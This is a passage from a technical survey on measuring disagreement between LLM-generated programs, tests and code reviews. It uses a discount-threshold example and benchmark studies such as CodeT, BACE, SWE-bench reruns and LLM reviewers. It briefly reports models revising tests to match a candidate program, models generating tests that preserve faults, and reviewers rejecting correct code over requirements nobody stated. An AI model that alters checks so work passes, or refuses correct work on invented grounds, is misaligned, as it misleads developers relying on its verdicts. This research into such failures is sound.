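Generating a second program is the best value, because it only doubles the cost of a single request and reveals the problem in at least a third of the tasks with an error. Going from ten programs to 50 raised the cost for all of MBPP from about $9 to $44, but raised the detection rate by only 9 percentage points. A higher temperature also raised the detection rate, at almost no extra cost.

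The number of inputs mattered least. Valentin and colleagues got a detection rate on HumanEval of 70% in one run with the default settings and 73% in another, so differences of two or three points may be chance. A hundred inputs were nearly as good as 10,000, probably because most wrong programs for these short tasks fail on many inputs. But the discount programs differ on only one total, so detecting their contradiction depends more on choosing the right input than on running many.

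### Symbolic execution and semantic entropy

Some methods look for an input on which the programs differ by analysing their code. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Sharma and David, 2025) uses symbolic execution, which replaces the input with a symbol and works out which conditions lead a program down each path. One discount program reduces the price when *t* ≥ 100 and the other when *t* > 100. A solver searching for a value that meets only one of these conditions will find *t* = 100, without needing a seed near the threshold.

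Sharma and David drew five programs per problem, compared them in pairs with a tool called CrossHair and grouped those that appeared equivalent. They then summarised the groups with semantic entropy, a measure that other researchers had developed for answers in ordinary language. If *p*(*c*) is the share of programs in cluster *c*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*(*c*) log₂ *p*(*c*),

where the sum runs over all clusters. For the shop's ten programs, this is −(0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3), or about 0.88 bits. It would be 0 if all ten agreed, 1 bit for an even split between two clusters, and 3.32 bits if all ten behaved differently. Sharma and David's printed formula leaves out the weight *p*(*c*) in front of the logarithm, so their scores are on a different scale.

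Entropy doesn't measure how often the clusters disagree. If the two groups charged different prices for every order, the shop's entropy would still be 0.88 bits, but its incoherence would be 0.42 instead of 0.0084. Entropy is more useful for measuring how much the model's interpretations of the task vary, and incoherence for estimating how many customers would notice.

On easy LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-3.5's top-ranked program tended to pass a smaller share of tests when the entropy score was higher (correlation −0.56). The probability that the model assigned to the program was a much weaker predictor of the share of tests passed (correlation 0.17).

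Longer programs have so many paths that CrossHair often can't check them all in time. Sharma and David counted two programs as equivalent if CrossHair found no difference between them within ten seconds, so a slow analysis can hide a contradiction. They also assumed that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. As a result, a single timed-out comparison can merge two clusters that differ.

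*Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (Wei, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of clustering programs on LiveCodeBench. Running the programs on generated inputs gave the scores that best matched correctness. Symbolic execution did much worse, even with 30 seconds per pair of programs, because it ran out of time and explored inputs that the task doesn't allow, such as a negative list length. To prevent the second problem, someone would have to write down the permitted inputs for each task.

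### Asking a language model whether programs are equivalent

When a developer can't run the code, for example because it needs a private database, a language model can compare the programs by reading them. In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had a model read two programs at a time and judge whether they would return the same outputs for all valid inputs. The first program starts a cluster. Each later program joins a cluster if the model judges it equivalent to that cluster's first member, and otherwise starts a new one. Functional entropy is the entropy of the resulting clusters.

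To judge whether ordinary texts agree, researchers often use a smaller model trained to detect whether one sentence follows from another. This doesn't work for code. On Python and SQL (a language for database queries), such a model grouped all the programs as equivalent for more than 80% of the tasks. Two programs that differ only in `>` and `>=` read almost the same, and their comments and variable names may be identical.

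Bouchard and colleagues compared the two approaches using five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 1,711 problems. For each problem, they generated one greedy output and ten samples at temperature 1. The scores below are AUROCs, which give the probability that a randomly chosen wrong program has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

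| Language | Functional entropy | Clusters from the text-based judge |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.83–0.86 | 0.50–0.53, with one model at 0.74 |
| Java | 0.63–0.70 | 0.48–0.56 |
| SQL | 0.67–0.84 | 0.47–0.58 |

The researchers ran the programs to check how the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had clustered them. In 93% to 97% of clusters with more than one member, all the members gave matching results. The judge's more common mistake was separating programs that behaved alike, which affected 10% to 18% of the Python programs and up to 45% of the SQL queries.

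A false separation wastes some of the developer's time, but a false merger hides a contradiction. The check may also have missed some false mergers, because it used a limited set of test inputs. If the judge had merged the two discount programs, for example, only a test with an order of 100 would have exposed the mistake. For SQL, the check compared only whether queries passed or failed, so two queries that failed in different ways counted as a match. Bouchard and colleagues recommend running the code whenever good tests and a safe environment are available.

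### Taking the size of a disagreement into account

*Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (He, Sharma and David, 2026) addresses a limitation of entropy, which doesn't measure how much the clusters differ. The paper describes two LiveCodeBench tasks on which ten programs split eight to two, giving an entropy of 0.72 bits for both. On one task, the clusters differed on one of ten inputs and the first program was correct, but on the other, they differed on all ten and every program was wrong.

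The distance *d*ᵢⱼ between clusters *i* and *j* is the share of inputs on which their results differ, with special rules for crashes. He and colleagues combine these distances into two scores:

- Semantic distance entropy (SDE) is the sum of *p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ*d*ᵢⱼ over all pairs of clusters. For the shop, it is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.0042.
- Dominant semantic distance entropy (DSDE) covers only differences from the program that the developer would see. It is 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006 if that program uses `>`, and 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014 if it uses `>=`.

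DSDE is the more useful score for deciding whether to trust a particular program. It gives a stronger warning when a developer receives the minority version, although that version may be right.

He and colleagues tested four models on LiveCodeBench, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.5, with ten programs and ten inputs per task. DSDE had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.84, compared with 0.53 to 0.69 for incoherence. The researchers attribute the advantage to measuring the size of disagreements, where earlier methods only record whether programs agree. That can't explain the advantage over incoherence, which already averages over inputs. If no program crashes, SDE is exactly half of the incoherence on the same inputs, so the two would rank tasks in the same order. Yet SDE scored 0.79 to 0.83, almost as high as DSDE. Incoherence must have scored lower for some other reason, such as different inputs, the treatment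 of crashes, or the way the researchers ran DiffTrust.

Between 20% and 27% of all runs crashed. If only one of two programs crashes on an input, that counts as a full disagreement. If both crash, it counts as 0.8 when the errors differ and 0.6 when they are the same. He and colleagues acknowledge that these weights are a guess, although fitting them to the data changed the AUROC by about 0.01 at most. The 0.6 weight is odd, because two programs that fail in the same way haven't disagreed.

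Three programs and three inputs were enough for an AUROC of 0.78 with GPT-4o-mini. The method therefore needs little computation to sort tasks by how doubtful they are, but three inputs would rarely include an order of exactly 100. The scores were also uninformative when a model almost never failed. On the easy problems, where Claude Opus 4.5's first program was correct 95% of the time, its DSDE had an AUROC of 0.48, which is no better than guessing. That figure is imprecise because there were so few failures. On the hard problems, the AUROC was 0.84.

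### Drawing programs from more than one model

All of these scores are low when a model repeats the same mistake. Wei and colleagues therefore combine programs from different models. For each easy problem in LiveCodeBench, they first drew six programs from each of two small models, then looked at the problems with at least three wrong programs. At least five of the six programs had the same wrong behaviour in 31% of these problems for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B. When they took three programs from each model instead, the figure fell to 6%.

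The entropy of the combined programs is the average entropy within each model plus a term for the disagreement between the models. If one model always writes `>` and another always writes `>=`, each has an entropy of zero, so sampling either model alone would never reveal the choice between the two operators. When the programs are combined, half use `>` and half use `>=`, and the entropy is 1 bit, all of it from the disagreement term.

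Wei and colleagues then compared entropy with the average share of tests that the programs passed, using 12 programs per problem. The correlation was −0.67 for Qwen3-8B alone and −0.74 for GLM4-9B alone, and combining the two also gave −0.74. The pair of gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-Coder-30B is stronger evidence that combining models helps, since it reached −0.71 when its members alone had −0.60 and −0.67. Combining the two largest models they tested, gpt-oss-120B and Qwen3-Coder-485B, brought no improvement over gpt-oss-120B alone.

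A second model also makes its own mistakes. If it is much weaker than the first, its errors will cause many of the disagreements, and the developer will spend time investigating correct programs. Two models can also make the same mistake, especially if they come from the same family. Pairs from the same family generally improved less in these experiments.

### Inputs and programs that cause trouble

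Changing inputs automatically can produce inputs that the task doesn't cover. In the first task that He and colleagues describe, a program must replace every digit of each number with that number's largest digit, so that 523 becomes 555, and add up the results. The ten programs disagreed only on negative numbers. Two crashed on the minus sign. The other eight treated it as another character to replace, so they would turn −12 into 222. Neither behaviour makes sense, and the description gives no rule for negative numbers. The disagreement would matter only if someone might use the program on negative numbers.

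Valid inputs can also miss the point where the programs disagree. Testers often measure coverage, the share of a program's lines and branches that run during testing. The inputs in this study covered 92% to 94% of lines and 87% to 89% of branches. Orders of 80 and 150 cover every line and branch of the discount programs but reveal no difference between them. It is better to also test the values at and next to every limit in the specification or the programs, which here are 99.99, 100 and 100.01.

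Realistic seed inputs also help. When He and colleagues generated inputs from the parameters' types, without any test cases from the benchmark, DSDE's AUROC on LiveCodeBench fell from 0.84 to 0.79 for GPT-4o-mini.

Time limits can create differences between programs. Valentin and colleagues stopped a program after 60 seconds, and He and colleagues after 0.2 seconds per input. With the shorter limit, a correct but slow program may fail where a fast one succeeds, which puts the two in different clusters. The difference is real if speed is part of the requirement, and a false alarm otherwise. Fewer than 2% of tasks in this study had any run that exceeded the limit.

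Rounding also causes false alarms, because two programs may add the same prices in a different order and get slightly different totals. A comparison of prices should allow for tiny differences or use whole cents.

Programs that use random numbers or the current time may return different results for the same input, as a function that creates voucher codes should. Running each program twice on the same input reveals this variation before anyone mistakes it for a contradiction between programs. Other programs have side effects, meaning that they do something besides return a result, such as change a file or a database. Two programs might return the same price while only one of them records the sale. To catch this, a tester has to compare the files and databases as well, and restore them after each run so that one program doesn't affect the next. The tester also has to isolate the programs from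 real systems, because running ten versions of an order function could otherwise charge a customer ten times.

He and colleagues encountered several of these problems at once in BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 tasks that rely on software libraries and often involve side effects, randomness or several valid results. Comparing results exactly put correct programs in different groups, so the researchers instead grouped programs by which of the specification's conditions their results met. With GPT-4o-mini, DSDE's AUROC was 0.67 on BigCodeBench and 0.84 on LiveCodeBench. Grouping by conditions also can't reveal a choice that the specification leaves open. For example, both discount programs meet every condition in the shop's specification, so they would be in the same group.

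## Contradictions in generated tests and in a model's judgement of its own code

Developers often ask a model for tests as well as for the program. A test pairs an input with an expected result, and a program passes if it returns that result. For the shop's function, one request for tests might produce this line:

```python
assert price(100) == 90
```

Another request might produce this one:

```python
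assert price(100) == 100
```

The two tests contradict each other because they expect different prices for the same order. If a developer put both in one file, at least one would fail whichever rule the program followed.

### Finding tests that contradict each other

The same input can appear in different tests as `price(100)`, `price(total=100.0)`, or `price(x)` after a line that sets `x` to 100. A tool that looks for contradictions therefore has to normalise the inputs by working out the actual values and putting them in one format. It can then group the tests by input and look for groups with more than one expected result. It also has to normalise the expected results, or 90 and 90.00 will look like a contradiction.

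This comparison misses tests that check a condition instead of an exact value. For example, `assert price(100) < 100` contradicts the test that expects 100. Running every test on every program can reveal such pairs, because no program will pass both tests. The developer can then read the pairs that no program passes to see whether they really contradict each other, since two compatible tests might each catch a different common bug.

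A developer can also choose one input and collect several predictions of its result. *DuET* (2026) does this by running generated programs on the input and by having a model work through pseudocode, an informal outline of the program, step by step. A small coding mistake can make a program's answer wrong, while the model is more likely to make a mistake in a long calculation. *DuET* takes a vote among the predictions, but for an order of 100, it would be more useful to show the shop's owner that the predictions disagree than to report the answer with the most votes.

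A generated test that prints `price(100)` without stating what the result should be can't contradict anything. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) describes a study by Chen and colleagues in which many tests written by coding agents were used to observe the program's behaviour and made few checks.

When a generated test is wrong, the mistake is usually in the expected result. Huang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *NEXUS*, had GPT-4.1-nano write tests from the task descriptions in seven benchmarks, then traced each wrong test to its cause by hand. On six benchmarks, including HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench, 80% to 91% of the wrong tests had a wrong expected result, and the rest had an invalid input. On the seventh, none had an invalid input. Some of these figures may come from very few tests, since HumanEval's 11.11% for invalid inputs matches one test in nine. GPT-4.1-nano is also a small model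 from 2025. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a test writer can choose an order of 100 as the input without knowing the discount rule, but needs the rule to work out the expected price.

Huang and colleagues' method, Nexus, has a model discuss the expected results in four roles, write a candidate program and run the tests on it. The model then revises any test that fails. On LiveCodeBench, 57.7% of the expected results from GPT-4.1-mini were correct with this method, against 46.3% for an earlier method that used only discussion. In the shop example, however, the revision could remove the contradiction without settling which result is correct. If the candidate program used `>`, the test expecting 90 would fail, and the model might change the 90 to 100.

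### Choosing a program by its agreement with the tests

*CodeT* (2022) introduced a way to choose among generated programs using generated tests, even though both may be wrong. A model writes many programs and many tests, and a tool runs every program on every test. Programs that pass and fail the same tests form a group, as *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) explains. CodeT scores each group by multiplying the number of programs in it by the number of tests they pass, then picks a program from the highest-scoring group.

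Suppose the model writes nine tests for the shop's ten programs. Five cover totals other than 100, three expect 100 for an order of 100, and one expects 90.

| | Seven programs with `>` | Three programs with `>=` |
|---|---|---|
| Other totals (5 tests) | 5 passed | 5 passed |
| Order of 100 costs 100 (3 tests) | 3 passed | 0 passed |
| Order of 100 costs 90 (1 test) | 0 passed | 1 passed |
| Score | 7 × 8 = 56 | 3 × 6 = 18 |

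CodeT would choose a program with `>`. Its score relies on wrong programs and wrong tests seldom agreeing, because there are many ways to be wrong. That is reasonable when the errors are random. But a model that prefers one reading of the shop's specification in its programs will probably prefer it in its tests too. Like a majority vote, the score then shows which reading the model favours rather than the one the owner wants. Silva and Perera (2026), in *BACE*, likewise criticise CodeT for failing when a wrong group is larger than the correct one.

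The tests have little influence here. If all four tests for an order of 100 expected 90, the three programs with `>=` would pass all nine tests and score 27. The seven with `>` would pass only the five easy tests but still win with 35. Without those five tests, the programs with `>=` would win 12 to 0.

*ACES* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by weighting the tests differently. It drops any test that all programs pass or all fail. It then sets aside one remaining test at a time, ranks the programs by the other tests, and checks whether the programs that pass the set-aside test rank higher than those that fail it. If they rank lower, the test gets a weight of zero. With four tests expecting 90, ACES would choose `>=`. With the original nine tests, the three expecting 100 would support each other, the single test expecting 90 would get no weight, and ACES would choose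 `>`.

Sun and colleagues prove that their weights favour correct programs if, on average, correct programs are more likely than wrong ones to pass a test. For the original nine tests, that condition fails if the owner wants 90. On benchmarks, the condition seems to hold often enough for the weights to help. Using about 200 programs and 500 tests per task from GPT-3.5-Turbo, the better of two versions of ACES chose a correct program for 84.2% of HumanEval tasks, 3.7 percentage points more than counting every test equally.

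*Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) also uses agreement to decide which tests to discard. In the shop's case, such a filter would probably remove the test expecting 90, the only one that suggests the specification has a second reading. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that tests should distinguish between incompatible readings, and that agreement among models doesn't establish what the requirement means.

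### Turning two programs into opposing tests

Silva and Perera's tool, BACE, creates contradictory tests on purpose. When two programs pass and fail the same tests, a model writes a script to generate inputs on which they might differ. If the programs return different outputs for an input, BACE saves two tests for it, each with one program's output as the expected result. For an order of 100, the two discount programs would give one test that expects 90 and another that expects 100. On an exact task, at least one test in each pair must be wrong.

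BACE gives every program and every test a probability of being correct, starting at 20%, and updates these probabilities as it runs the programs on the tests. It treats any worked examples in the task description as certainly correct. Passing one multiplies a program's odds of being correct by up to five, while failing one rules the program out. A test's probability then rises when programs that are likely to be correct pass it.

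Suppose the shop's specification includes the example "an order of 150 costs 135", which all ten programs pass. Applying Silva and Perera's formulas once, with the largest permitted update, raises the test expecting 100 to 99.6% and lowers the test expecting 90 to about 4%, only because seven programs use `>` and three use `>=`. If the example were "an order of 100 costs 90", it would rule out the seven programs with `>`, so the test expecting 90 would rise to about 96% and the test expecting 100 would fall below 1%. The opposing tests show that the programs disagree about whether an order of exactly 100 gets the discount, but BACE can reliably settle this only if the description contains an example that bears on it.

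Silva and Perera tested BACE on 80 LiveCodeBench problems published after March 2025. With gpt-oss-120b, BACE solved 72.5%, compared with 67.5% for CodeSIM, a method that doesn't generate tests. The difference is uncertain because CodeSIM's results varied by several points over three runs. AgentCoder treats generated tests as correct, but wrong tests can lead a model to "repair" a correct program. It solved only 52.1%, fewer than the 57.5% that the model solved without any of these methods.

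### Tests that preserve a program's faults

A developer with only one program often runs it first, then includes its code when asking for tests. If the program uses `>`, the model can read the code and write a test that expects an order of 100 to cost 100. If the program uses `>=`, the test may expect 90. Each program passes its own tests, so the contradiction stays hidden unless someone runs one program's tests on the other. *From Candidate Admission to Task-Level Return* (2026) therefore distinguishes passing tests generated together with the code from passing a separate reference suite.

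In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) measured how much the code affects a model's judgement of the expected result. They gave four models a correct expected result, the documentation, and either correct code or code with an inserted bug. GPT-4o-mini accepted the expected result in 60% of cases with correct code but 47% with buggy code. For the other three models, acceptance fell by 7 to 16 percentage points.

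In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (October 2026), Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis followed such tests through the history of three large Python projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They created 60,780 faulty versions of the code from 145 pull requests (proposed code changes) by making small edits, such as replacing one comparison operator with another. They kept the faults that the project's own tests missed but that a model could write a test to detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests for the faulty code without seeing the original, with up to six attempts to make each test pass.

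Charoosaei and colleagues ran each test on both the faulty and the original code:

| Where the test passes | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only on the faulty code, so it preserves the fault | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Only on the original code, so it reveals the fault | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| On both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| On neither | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

In one SciPy case, the fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so calling the function with its default settings caused an error. The model wrote a test that passes only if this error occurs. The few tests that revealed a fault failed on the code the model was given, so an ordinary test generator would have discarded them.

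If a developer later corrects the shop's program from `>` to `>=`, a test that expects 100 will fail, and the correction will look like a new bug.

To see how long the tests would last, Charoosaei and colleagues reinserted each fault into later versions of the project, covering up to 49 further pull requests. By the end, 83% to 91% of the fault-preserving tests still passed only on the faulty code. Almost all the others left the analysis because developers had rewritten the code that contained the fault. This persistence isn't surprising, since a test's behaviour is unlikely to change while the code it checks stays the same. More worryingly, the projects' own tests caught these faults only 36% of the time in SciPy, 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

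The researchers also combined faults from successive pull requests in one codebase. At the end of the history, generated tests preserved 83% to 92% of these faults, and the projects' own tests detected only 14% to 30%. These figures describe a bad case, because the faults were artificial, the existing tests had already missed them, and nobody reviewed the generated tests. They don't show how many tests in real projects preserve faults.

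### Flaky tests

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on unchanged code, so its results contradict each other from one run to the next. The tests expecting 90 and 100 are not flaky, because each always gives the same result on a given program. As with programs, running each test several times reveals inconsistent results.

Berndt, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests*, had GPT-4o and Mistral Large extend the test suites of the database systems SAP HANA, MySQL, SQLite and DuckDB. They ran each test 30 times, enough to catch 99% of tests that fail on 15% of runs. They found 115 flaky tests in total, and flaky tests made up at most 0.7% of the passing tests for any combination of model and system. For SQLite and DuckDB, 99 of the generated tests were flaky, while none of the developers' own tests were.

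In 72 of the 115 flaky tests, all of them for DuckDB, the model wrote a check that passes only if a query returns rows in a certain order, although the query doesn't specify one. Such a query is an inexact task because more than one order is correct.

Models can also copy flakiness from existing tests. Berndt and colleagues showed the models tests to which they had added a check that randomly fails half the time. The models copied the check into about two thirds of the new tests for SAP HANA and half of those for MySQL.

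### Contradictory verdicts on the same code

Instead of writing tests, a model can judge directly whether a program is correct. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies of test oracles, and in 16 of them the model was the judge. A model's verdicts can conflict with each other, or with the reasons it gives for them.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Fight Fire with Fire*, asked GPT-3.5 to write correct programs and then asked it whether each one was correct. They used 164 tasks from a multilingual version of HumanEval for each of five programming languages. The model rejected between 3 and 11 of its own faulty programs per language, and up to 5 of its correct ones. They call this a self-contradictory hallucination. The term fits only if the model approved the code by writing it, and the only evidence of approval is that the request asked for correct code.

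Rewording the question gives clearer evidence. When Yu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether each of the 164 Python programs was correct, it rejected 6. When they stated that the program was incorrect and asked whether that was true, it rejected 51, so at least 45 programs received opposite verdicts. With the second wording, the model caught 20 of the 48 faulty programs instead of 6, but it also rejected 31 correct ones.

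In another case, GPT-3.5 wrote a correct program that adds the cubes of the first *n* even numbers. Asked for a test report, it gave 216 as the expected result for *n* = 3, followed by the calculation 8 + 64 + 216 = 288. The program returned 288, but the model compared this with 216 and concluded that the program was wrong.

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, March 2026) reports similar problems in five later models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models reviewed a correct and a faulty program for each of more than 700 tasks. When asked only for a yes or no, GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct HumanEval programs. When it also had to explain its verdict and fix any fault, it rejected 73%, so at least 47% of the correct programs passed the yes-or-no review but failed the longer one. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rejection rate rose less, from 26% to 36%.

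Jin and Chen then had GPT-4o check whether each explanation supported its verdict. Contradictions made up roughly 2% to 5% of the reviews by these four models:

| Model | Contradictions | Rejected the code but described it as correct | Accepted the code but described a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61 | 93% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 147 | 12% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 | 27% | 73% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 158 | 28% | 72% |

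An automated review tool that reads only the yes-or-no verdict will miss any fault mentioned in the explanation of an approval. The counts depend on how GPT-4o interpreted the explanations, including its own.

About 13% of the explanations for rejecting correct code wrongly claimed a boundary error, such as `<` in place of `<=`. Another 14% relied on a requirement that wasn't in the description. For example, a reviewer of the shop's program could insist that "the threshold is 100" must include an order of exactly 100.

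Running the code can expose some of these false objections. Jin and Chen ran the model's proposed fix alongside the original program. They overturned the rejection if only the original passed the tests, or if both passed and gave the same outputs, since the fix had then changed nothing the tests could detect. Across the five models, this reduced the average rejection rate for correct HumanEval programs from 55% to 16%. But the method used the benchmark's own tests, and developers seldom have an equivalent.

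## How often repeated outputs disagree

Studies measure disagreement in different ways. Some count the tasks on which any of the programs differ, and others count the pairs of programs that differ or the inputs on which they differ. Studies of coding agents usually count the tasks that one run solves and another doesn't. The same set of programs can have a high rate of disagreement by one measure and a rate near zero by another.

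### What a rate can count

In the shop example, seven of the ten programs use `>` and three use `>=`, and we again assume that 2% of orders come to exactly 100.

| What the study counts | Result for the shop |
|---|---|
| Tasks on which the ten programs don't all behave alike | 1 of 1 |
| Pairs of programs that differ on at least one input | 21 of 45 (47%) |
| Possible order totals on which the programs differ | 1 of 20,001 |
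| Chance that two different programs charge a random customer different prices | 0.9% |
| Programs that fail the tests | 0, 3 or 7 of 10 |

The last row depends on the tests. If no test covers an order of 100, all ten programs pass. If one does, either three or seven programs fail, depending on the price the test checks for.

Knowing one of these rates isn't enough to work out the others. If a model's programs differ on 5% of inputs on average, they might disagree a little on every task, or disagree completely on one task in twenty and never on the rest. The rate also depends on which inputs are tested. If two programs differ only at exactly 100, a tester who tries only 99.99, 100 and 100.01 will find a difference on a third of the inputs.

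The number of tasks with conflicting programs also rises with the number of programs requested per task. If the model writes `>` 70% of the time and the other rule 30% of the time, the chance of getting both rules is 42% with two programs, 83% with five, and 97% with ten. A study that requests ten programs per task will therefore report more tasks with conflicts than one that requests five, even for the same model. The chance that two new programs differ is 42% regardless of how many the researchers request.

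### Early ChatGPT models

Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic measurement in *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*. They took 829 tasks from HumanEval and two collections of harder problems, CodeContests and APPS, and sent each task to GPT-3.5 five times at temperature 1. They ran the five programs on the benchmarks' own tests and recorded every output, so they could tell whether two wrong programs were wrong in the same way.

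| | CodeContests | APPS | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with no test on which all five programs agreed | 76% | 51% | 48% |
| Test outputs that differed between two programs, on average | 73% | 53% | 33% |
| Tasks on which one program passed every test and another passed none | 4% | 10% | 40% |
| Tests passed, on average | 16% | 42% | 63% |

The first row contains the paper's best-known figures. A single bad program can put a task in this row, so Ouyang and colleagues' conclusion from these figures, that in most cases ChatGPT wrote programs with "completely different semantics", is too strong. If four programs behave identically and the fifth crashes on every test, the five never all agree, although six of the ten pairs match on every test. On HumanEval, two programs for the same task gave the same output on 67% of tests on average.

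The third row shows the opposite trend from the first two. The programs for CodeContests disagreed the most, but a complete change from passing to failing was rarest there. GPT-3.5 seldom solved these problems, so most of the disagreement was between wrong programs. CodeContests also has about 204 tests per task, compared with about 9 for HumanEval, and a program is less likely to pass every test when there are more of them.

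The researchers counted two outputs as equal if both programs stopped with the same error message. Without those cases, agreement between two programs on CodeContests falls from 27% to 19%.

GPT-4 was more consistent than GPT-3.5 on CodeContests at temperature 1. Its programs failed to all agree on even one test in 46% of tasks, compared with 76% for GPT-3.5. At temperature zero, the two models were almost equal, at 41% and 44%. GPT-3.5's rate at temperature zero was 27% on APPS and 18% on HumanEval. When GPT-3.5 generated five programs in a single request at temperature zero, their text was identical. The programs differed only across separate requests, which fits the explanation that rounding changes with the other work on the server.

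Both models are now several generations old, so these rates are mainly of historical interest. Ouyang and colleagues checked 76 papers on code generation from January 2022 to July 2023 and found that only 21% took variation between requests into account.

### Sixteen models on short programming tasks

Valentin and colleagues also report incoherence, the chance that two programs disagree on a random input, from the experiment that gave the detection rates. These are the averages over all tasks in each benchmark:

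| Model | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o | 11.2% | 4.8% |
| Ministral 8B | 16.4% | 9.1% |
| Average of all 16 models | 12.0% | 5.6% |

On HumanEval, programs from Ministral 8B, a small model, disagreed three times as often as programs from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gap was smaller on MBPP. Because DiffTrust sometimes compares a program with itself, the averages for two different programs would be slightly higher, about 13% and 6%.

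The rate is probably higher on MBPP because it describes each task in a short sentence, which leaves open many questions that the worked examples in HumanEval's tasks answer.

The 5.6% on HumanEval is not directly comparable with the 33% that Ouyang and colleagues found for GPT-3.5. Ouyang and colleagues used temperature 1 and ran the benchmark's few tests, while Valentin and colleagues used temperature 0.6 and generated 1,000 inputs. Newer models probably account for part of the difference, but these two results aren't enough to determine how much more consistent models became.

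### When the description leaves something out

Both studies used benchmark descriptions that were meant to be clear. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis measured disagreement on deliberately flawed descriptions. They used ambiguous, incomplete and contradictory versions of each of 378 MBPP tasks, and underspecified versions of 164 HumanEval tasks and 182 LiveCodeBench problems. The LiveCodeBench problems dated from 2025 or later, after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorised the solutions.

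Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B wrote up to 25 programs for each description at temperature 0.8. The researchers sorted the programs into behavioural clusters using the original benchmark's test inputs. As soon as a second cluster appeared, they counted the task as divided and stopped. With ten programs, these shares of tasks were divided:

| Model | MBPP, ambiguous | MBPP, incomplete | MBPP, contradictory | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
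|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 34% | 35% | 13% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50% | 44% | 43% | 24% | 47% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27% | 50% | 43% | 10% | 56% |

Even for the contradictory tasks, all ten programs behaved alike more than half the time, so a flawed description often produces no visible disagreement. A later section covers whether the shared behaviour is the intended one.

The flawed descriptions still increased disagreement. Richter and Papadakis also measured incoherence, which they call inconsistency, and report that for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only model this figure covers, it was 2.79 times as high on the flawed descriptions as on the originals. The model's inconsistency with ten programs was 15.8% on the ambiguous MBPP tasks and 2.7% on the underspecified HumanEval tasks. Both are well below the shares of divided tasks in the table, because two programs can match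 on most inputs and still be placed in different clusters.

LiveCodeBench has the highest disagreement rates for two of the three models, but missing information probably isn't the main reason. Removing information from the problems lowered the share that a single program solved by only two to three percentage points. The original problems were already hard, with single programs solving between 28% and 37% of them, and a model that can't solve a problem can write many different wrong programs.

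Some of the MBPP rates rise too quickly with the number of programs. For Qwen3-32B, 14% of the ambiguous tasks were divided after five programs, 27% after ten and 76% after 25. Of the tasks undivided after five programs, 85% remained undivided after five more. A task on which ten programs have agreed should be at least as likely to stay undivided through the next five as a task on which only five have agreed. At least 61% or so of the tasks undivided after ten programs (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85) should then have stayed undivided after another 15, but only 33% did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows a similar jump between five programs and ten.

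Independent requests to an unchanged model shouldn't produce this pattern. One possible cause is caching, in which a provider stores an earlier output and returns it again. Richter and Papadakis tried to prevent this by using different sessions and access keys, but the first few programs may still have been less varied than the later ones. The LiveCodeBench rates look more regular, at 45%, 50% and 57% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

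### What a changed test result proves about a coding agent

Researchers usually test a coding agent by giving it a known fault to repair and running the project's tests on the result. They can't simply run ten versions of one function and compare the outputs, because an agent may edit several files in a large project. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for such repairs, contains 500 tasks based on real problem reports from software projects.

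If the repair from one run passes the tests and the repair from another fails the same tests, the two repairs must behave differently, unless a test is flaky. If the tests are also correct, the failing repair is wrong.

Two programs that both fail a test may still behave differently. If a test expects an order of 100 to cost 90, one program may charge 100 and another may crash, but each is recorded only as a failure. Two programs that both pass can also disagree on inputs that no test covers. The share of tasks on which the repairs behave differently is therefore at least as large as the share whose result changes. For example, an agent that fails every task has a rate of zero, no matter how much its repairs vary.

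### Repeated runs on SWE-bench Verified

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran agents on all 500 tasks ten times in each set-up. They combined three models with two scaffolds (the programs that give a model its tools and pass the results back to it) and two temperatures, for 60,000 runs in total. They give detailed results for two agents, each at the temperature its developers recommend:

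| | DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym | Devstral-2 with nano-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved in one run, on average | 34.4% | 63.5% |
| Tasks solved at least once in five runs | 52.9% | 76.2% |
| Tasks solved in all five runs | 15.5% | 49.1% |
| Tasks solved in some of the five runs but not all | 37.4% | 27.1% |

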